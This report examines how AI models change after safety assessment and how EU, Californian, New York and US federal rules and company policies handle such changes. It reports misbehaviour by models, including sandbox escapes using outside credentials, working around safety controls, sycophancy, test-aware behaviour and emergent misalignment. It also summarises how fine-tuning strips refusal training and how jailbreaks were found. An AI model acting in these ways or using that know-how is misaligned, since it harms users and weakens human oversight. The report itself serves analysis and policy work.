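Many makers of these devices will not control the model they depend on. A cloud company could update the model without telling them, and so change their product. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to detect such a change. This could alert a maker within a day, but only if the new model behaves differently on the test questions.

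## What changes in an AI model after it has been assessed, and how much can it matter?

An update can make an AI model safer, remove a safeguard or leave the model about as safe as before, and the size of the update is a poor guide to which will happen. Routine fine-tuning has made models comply with harmful requests noticeably more often. In July 2025, the accidental restoration of a few old instructions led the chatbot Grok to praise Hitler, although nobody had retrained the model.

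### New checkpoints

A new checkpoint can strengthen some parts of a safety case while weakening others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses Anthropic's Claude models to search its code for security holes, a skill that would also help an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. The comparison may understate the gain because earlier models had already found the easier bugs, although the two searches may also have differed in scale.

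In another respect the newer model was safer. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A safety case written for an earlier version could therefore overstate the risk of this behaviour and understate the model's ability to break into computers.

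Improvements like this can arrive after people have started to use a model. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that all the severe incidents of reckless behaviour Anthropic observed involved earlier versions of that model, which lacked some of its most effective training. But Anthropic had already tested those versions extensively inside the company and shared them with some outside pilot users.

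### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a checkpoint that got worse is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the case.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single model. This time the adjustments were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a new reward signal, a score that pushes the model towards some answers and away from others during training. The score came from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

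Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. As with the bunks on the gas platform, the effect was cumulative, but here all the changes arrived in one release.

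The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Automated tests of subjects such as maths, coding and chat "generally looked good".
- Safety evaluations could have blocked the release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

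OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and its published principles discouraged the behaviour. It released the update because the test results were good, despite the unease of a few testers, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

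OpenAI gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. The explanation is the company's own, but OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which its testers were right and its managers overruled them. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release. A sycophancy test should detect a repeat of this failure, but it will not detect other behaviours that nobody has thought to measure.

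### Fine-tuning on harmless data

When customers fine-tune a model, it can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even if the training data contains nothing dangerous. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment on seven chat models. The researchers fine-tuned each model three times on each of several datasets and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before and after. They mostly used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

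Three of the datasets contained general instructions and answers.

| Dataset | Fine-tunes with weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 percentage points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 percentage points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 of 21 | 15 percentage points |

Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA, and left models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

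Fine-tuning on datasets for a single task mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A company that fine-tunes a model only to make it a better maths tutor therefore can't assume that it will still refuse the requests it refused before.

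Even repeating the same fine-tune gives different results. The three runs for each model and dataset differed only in their seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Harmful compliance varied between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs were on the safe side of the researchers' threshold and others were not. A developer who repeats a fine-tune therefore has to test the result again.

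These experiments used models that researchers could download and train. The largest commercial models may respond differently, and their developers can add filters that fine-tuning does not remove.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

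Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused more misalignment than the insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Matching sets of correct answers had no such effect. The team also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

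Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A malicious character would give bad car advice, so training on bad car advice strengthens the internal pattern for that character and makes its other habits more likely too. The evidence for this is fairly good. When the researchers artificially strengthened one such pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and suppressing the pattern in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

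*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports how fine-tuning changed a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of its answers to the evaluation questions were aligned. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% were misaligned.

Later work has found several conditions that weaken the effect:

- **Format.** *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of three datasets and changed only the format of the prompts. The effect fell by 52.5% on average.
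- **Mixing.** In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat. Only one of six models became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers.
- **Source.** Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination. These did not reliably cause the effect, but artificial questions and answers made from the same pages did.

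It is less clear how easily a developer can repair such a model. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw Qwen2.5-14B recover even faster, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

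Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the percentages depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. They tested eight models and found that two with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

Emergent misalignment is therefore a real effect that several teams have reproduced, but a customer who fine-tunes on varied human-written documents is less likely to see it than the headline results suggest. Inspecting the data does not fully protect against it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers, then removed any lists that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment.

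### Instructions and the Grok incidents

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt, without changing the weights. xAI, the developer of Grok, had three public failures involving such edits in 2025.

In February, an xAI engineer instructed Grok to censor posts that accused the company's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company blamed an unauthorised change by an employee. xAI promised constant monitoring and new controls to stop staff from editing the system prompt without permission.

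The July failure had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok on the social network X, and the update was live for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Dataconomy quotes two of them, "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online.

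xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*. That is probably true of the sudden change, because the behaviour started with the update. But the instructions could only bring out something that the model had already learned, and an expert quoted by PolitiFact noted that part of Grok's training data came from posts on X. With a different model, the same lines might have done less harm. The controls that xAI announced in May were also aimed at unauthorised edits to the prompt, whereas the July instructions arrived through a software update.

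### Tools and extra computation

Scaffolding determines which systems a model can reach. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Actions that would have been harmless in the simulation therefore affected real systems, without any change to the models' weights.

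Scaffolding can also give a model more attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and its scaffolding lets it try 20 times and keeps any answer that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 64%. The gain is usually smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

More computation alone can improve a model's results. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems in an American school maths competition when it gave one answer to each. With the same weights, the score rose to 83% when o1 produced 64 answers to each problem and the most common one counted, and to 93% when it produced 1,000 answers and a separate scoring system ranked them. Someone with a larger budget than the original testers may therefore get abilities from a model that the testers' report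 doesn't cover.

More computation does not always improve performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, at its "high" setting rather than its maximum.

### Safeguards

Safeguards can be the only difference between two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If Fable's safeguards failed, every user would have something close to Mythos.

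Developers adjust these safeguards between versions. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 overall, and 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which could be true if the old filters blocked many harmless requests. But a count of blocked requests doesn't show whether the new filters raise fewer false alarms or miss more attacks, so a safety case would also need to include the results of skilled people's attempts to get past them.

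Britain's AI Security Institute tries to get past the safeguards on AI models. The time its testers needed to find a universal, or general-purpose, jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards on every system.

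Anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its refusal training with much less effort. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes 2024 experiments on Llama 2-Chat and Mixtral, two model families with public weights. The original models refused 100% of unsafe instructions, but only about 1% after fine-tuning on a dataset designed to remove their safeguards. Another team used 340 examples to remove the refusals of GPT-4, which OpenAI kept on its own servers.

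### Why tests can miss a change

Some changes are too small or too rare for a test to detect. Suppose a developer asks the old and new versions of a model 100 dangerous questions each, and the number of harmful answers rises from five to ten. The new model may be twice as likely to give harmful answers, but a difference of five could easily be due to chance. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, the model worked around safety controls or exceeded its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of showing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take around 30,000 tasks.

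Searches of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for its cybersecurity incidents and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to match the teams' submissions, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But the teams reported significant problems, which Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), attributed at least partly to the product and its tools. A better interface might have produced a higher figure without any change to the model's weights.

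Sometimes the test covers an earlier checkpoint than the one released. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based that view on an early snapshot and reached it on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Its assessment can't cover any training that Anthropic did between the snapshot and the release.

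A further difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during automated audits and found signs, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because if a model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test, an update that makes it do so more often could improve its scores without making it any safer in use.

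Looking inside a model may reveal some changes earlier than testing its behavior. Wang and colleagues mixed varying amounts of bad data into good training data. At 5% bad data, the internal pattern for a malicious character was already more active, but the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The score rose above zero only at higher shares. The researchers knew which pattern to watch, though, which a developer facing an unfamiliar problem would not.

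### Models that learn while people use them

All these tests rely on the model being fixed. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then releases it. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing in response to users, so the model people used in June would differ from the one that passed its tests in January.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. The assistant learns that people who argue with a refusal are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. The original test result is then no longer accurate, even though nobody attacked the assistant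 or decided to update it.

Continual learning is harder to undo than the memory that chatbots already have, because a developer can delete a harmful document that a chatbot looks up but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Testing more often would not fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. In January 2026, the Initiative thought that continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for frontier models.

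### How the evidence compares

| Change | Clearest result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Use of outside credentials or files fell from 39% to 3.1% of scenarios | Developer's own test, across more than one update |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Median rise of 15 to 22 points in harmful compliance | Controlled experiments on seven models |
| Narrow fine-tuning on bad answers | From under 5% to over 40% of answers not aligned | Controlled experiments by several teams |
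| System prompt | Grok praised Hitler within 16 hours | One company's account of a real incident |
| Extra computation | Maths score rose from 74% to 93% | Developer's own test, of ability only |
| Removal of refusal training | Refusals fell from 100% to about 1% | Experiments on models with public weights |
| Continual learning | None yet for frontier models | Reasoning about a future design |

The evidence is best for fine-tuning, because researchers can change one thing and compare the same model before and after. However, most of the models studied were small or old. The evidence on checkpoints covers the most capable models, but it comes largely from their developers, who change many things at once and choose what to publish.

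The evidence for system prompts is the hardest to generalise. xAI has not published a comparison of Grok with and without the old instructions, so nobody outside the company can say how much each line contributed. The incident shows that changing a few lines can do serious harm in less than a day. None of the fine-tuning experiments could show this, because the public was not using those models.

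## What must AI developers already do when a model changes?

A developer that substantially changes one of its most capable models must usually reassess the risks, publish a report, or both. The EU's rules and the new US state laws don't make the developer wait for a regulator to accept the result, whereas a British offshore operator must do so after a material change. US federal officials have come closest to requiring approval. They forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to limit a release two weeks later, although the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement at the start of June.

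### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

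A Code of Practice, rather than the Act itself, specifies when a changed model needs a fresh assessment. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. The Code is voluntary, so a company may comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission gained its enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, only in August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to the Act, but mainly to delay the separate rules on high-risk AI systems.

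### Lighter tests and full assessments

Under the Code, a developer carries out both full assessments of its models and lighter tests, which may be fully automated. It runs the lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. The developer chooses these points and must describe and justify them in its Safety and Security Framework. They can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development, who has access, or the tools and computation available to the model in use. For example, one company might test every month and another each time training computation doubles. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate more widely or carry out a full assessment.

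In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The developer must carry out a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market, and again whenever something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe enough.

The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most risks and methods. A developer that made a material change every month would barely finish one assessment before the next was due. The Code reduces this burden by letting developers reuse earlier work that still applies, much as HSE assesses only the marked revisions to an offshore safety case. But reuse is safe only if the developer knows which parts the change did not affect, and the fine-tuning experiments showed that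 this can be hard to tell without testing.

The developer must also assess the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. This review of the company's procedures can show that a trigger point is badly chosen, but it doesn't replace an assessment of any particular model.

### The Model Report

Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Much of the report resembles a safety case. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the tests and safeguards, and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

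It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is probably the Code's most useful idea for managing change. On the imaginary gas platform, the list would include "more than 80 people on board", and a manager ordering more bunks could check it without reading a thousand pages. For an AI model, the list might include outsiders becoming able to fine-tune the model, or a filter missing more than a stated share of dangerous requests.

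The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five kinds of grounds.

| Ground for an update | Possible example |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the report has come about | Testers find that the filter misses more requests than the report allowed for |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially | The developer gives it internet access or far more computation per task |
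| Its use has changed materially | Customers connect it to software that runs power stations |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved it or a similar model | Another company's model breaks out of a test environment |
| The original assessment now looks materially inaccurate | Researchers show that similar models behave better when they recognise a test |

The last two cover new knowledge, as Australia's offshore rules do. Unlike those rules, the Code doesn't expressly mention a series of small changes, although a developer that noticed their combined effect would have grounds for an update.

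If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish the full assessment and the new report before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for an update. Grok's old instructions came back by accident in July 2025, so even if they had undermined a Model Report, the stricter deadline arguably would not have applied. A developer cannot assess a change it doesn't know it is making, so the rule depends heavily on good control of the software around a model.

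The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. It may take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The release has to wait for the reassessment but not for the notification, so people could be using the new version of the model before the Office has the full report.

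### The six-month update

The Code also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The updated report must include a version number and a list of what has changed and why, which should spare officials the trouble HSE's inspectors had with unmarked revisions.

The developer can skip updating its report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last one. It can also do so if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

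The first exception makes the six-month update much weaker than an offshore or nuclear periodic review, which could reveal the unrecorded hole in the firewall. Under the Code, a developer that believes nothing has changed doesn't have to check again on the six-month date. Its monitoring and lighter tests continue, and new research could still require it to update the report, but only if someone notices that the research matters.

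The developer must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model" it has already assessed. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with its report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

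The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

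Suppose a developer's flagship model scores 80 on a general test and 60 on a biology test. A smaller, cheaper version that scores 72 and 51 and has the same filters would probably qualify. A later version with the same scores as the flagship but looser biology filters would meet the second condition but fail the third. A new flagship that scores 90 and 75 would fail the second.

A model that qualifies needs no independent evaluation, and the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it or publish a summary of its Model Report. The developer must still report to the AI Office and explain why the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on the market after the main argument for its safety has failed, although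 the developer still has a separate duty to keep risks acceptable.

The exemption could also let risk rise gradually. The Code is unclear on whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next. If it can, a developer could disregard a minor increase each time, and the tenth version might be much riskier than the first, much as doses can rise over successive changes under the American nuclear rule. Comparing every version with the last one that had a full outside evaluation would prevent this.

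### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out how much computation went into training it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

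When the original developer trains a model further after the first large training run, the guidelines instead count that training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. The developer therefore can't avoid updating its Model Report by calling a new checkpoint a small fine-tune.

A third is a very high threshold for outside modifiers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters will fall far below it, which is sensible, because few hospitals could write a Model Report. But the researchers who removed GPT-4's refusals used only 340 examples. The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the original developer to consider fine-tuning attacks when it designs and tests its safeguards, but the developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are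 public.

### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. It covers "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of one already in use.

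Every frontier developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, the document companies already publish with major models. Developers may publish the report when they release the model, so the law requires no waiting period.

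The Act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". British nuclear operators likewise write their own grading schemes, but ONR's inspectors check them and can stop a modification. In California, it would be hard to challenge a company for choosing a lax definition, but easier if the company broke its own definition, because the law requires it to comply with its framework and prohibits materially false statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

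A large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The annual review, like the EU's, covers the company's procedures rather than each model.

The Act counts computation cumulatively, so an update can bring a model under the law for the first time. If the original training took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and later reinforcement learning adds 0.2 × 10²⁶, the total passes the threshold even though neither stage does alone.

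"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so moving it from research machines into everyday use by staff does not require a transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential.

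### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment added a transparency report requirement that mirrors California's.

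New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording as California's law to define which updates count. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the trigger as a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that, as in California, the developer's framework must address when a modification is large enough to require disclosure.

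A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, and might use them to clarify what counts as a substantial modification. That could help smaller developers, who may not know how cautious to be, as well as the public.

Companies that only build applications on other people's models have no duties as frontier developers under the New York law. This includes companies that access a model through an online service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Someone who gives an existing model dangerous new tools may therefore not have to report this, even though tools and other scaffolding can matter as much as new weights.

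Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state. Auditors could examine a sample of updates to check how the company classified them, as ONR's inspectors do with nuclear modifications. This could be more useful than another published report if auditors choose the sample themselves.

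### The federal government's "voluntary" access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under this wording, a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology would not qualify.

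The access lasts "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That release comes before the public release, from which many people mistakenly count the 30 days. The same section says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance.

The disclaimer followed objections to an earlier draft of the order. Lawfare reports that the draft allowed for 90 days and that the White House cancelled its signing only hours beforehand. Critics feared the draft would slow American companies in their race with China, and some worried that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. OpenAI said within days of the final order that it would comply.

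Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, nonetheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the same author, sets out the argument through what happened next:

- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.
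- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.
- On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

According to the article, no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps show the government deciding when the public may use a model. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had little real freedom to do so.

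The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June, with less evidence. The foundation is right-leaning and the Center for American Progress is left-leaning, so the argument isn't simply partisan. It is persuasive about those two releases, but it is less clear that two interventions in one month make a lasting system. Even Conner, writing for the Center, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner objects that no statute sets the standards or gives a company a clear way to challenge the decision.

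Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as relying on broad executive discretion. This discretion is the main difference from the offshore and nuclear systems. A British platform operator can read the test for a material change and plan around a three-month period. The White House finished its AI framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still refusing to release details in early November.

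The executive order refers to models under development and doesn't mention new checkpoints, extra tools or weaker safeguards on a model that is already public. The framework may cover these changes, but because of its secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether a company has to show the government every update to a covered model or only its next flagship.

### What the companies' own policies require

Developers wrote triggers for new assessments into their safety policies before any of these laws took effect, and the early triggers relied on increases in computation. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective computation", a measure of the amount of training adjusted for improvements in technique, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first policy, from May 2024, aimed for tests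 after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first policy set its threshold at a twofold increase.

These triggers were easy to check, at least for someone inside the company. They were also crude, because the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably not have set off any of them.

Anthropic replaced its triggers in version 3 of its policy, in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those in the last one, it must explain how the new model affects the analysis. This combines a periodic review with a change trigger, although the company decides what "significantly" means.

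OpenAI's April 2025 policy depends more on the kind of change. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. An incremental update is covered only if it brings an unexpected and significant increase in capability, but OpenAI has to test the update to find out whether it does.

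In November 2026, OpenAI added safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. Unlike California's transparency report, these reviews cover use inside the company. Because they are triggered by a move between stages, they don't by themselves cover a change made within one stage, such as a new checkpoint of a model that staff already use.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy calls for a risk assessment when the company first makes a frontier model available externally. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches one of the policy's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before release.

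All three companies have therefore moved away from fixed multiples of computation towards judgements about capability. These fit the evidence better but give outsiders less to check. The judgement may have legal force in California if a company includes the trigger in its SB 53 framework, because the company must then comply with the framework.

### Disputes over whether a release was new enough

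OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. When the model came to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it introduced no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

That is a reasonable answer for risks that grow with ability, and it resembles the EU's "similarly safe" exemption. It is much weaker for behaviour. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code, a difference that comparing the models' intelligence could not have revealed.

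OpenAI's excuse would also fail under SB 53 if the model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The law would then count it as a frontier model even if the company had a better one, whereas OpenAI was using "frontier" to mean the best available.

Google faced a similar complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card. Google replied that it had already tested the model for safety, that the first release was experimental, and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. But people were using the model during those weeks, so calling it experimental made little difference to their exposure to any risks.

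SB 53 would probably make this defence harder. The law exempts models that a company shares for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating them. A developer could argue that a public trial has this purpose, but that is difficult to argue for a product that anyone can use for everyday work.

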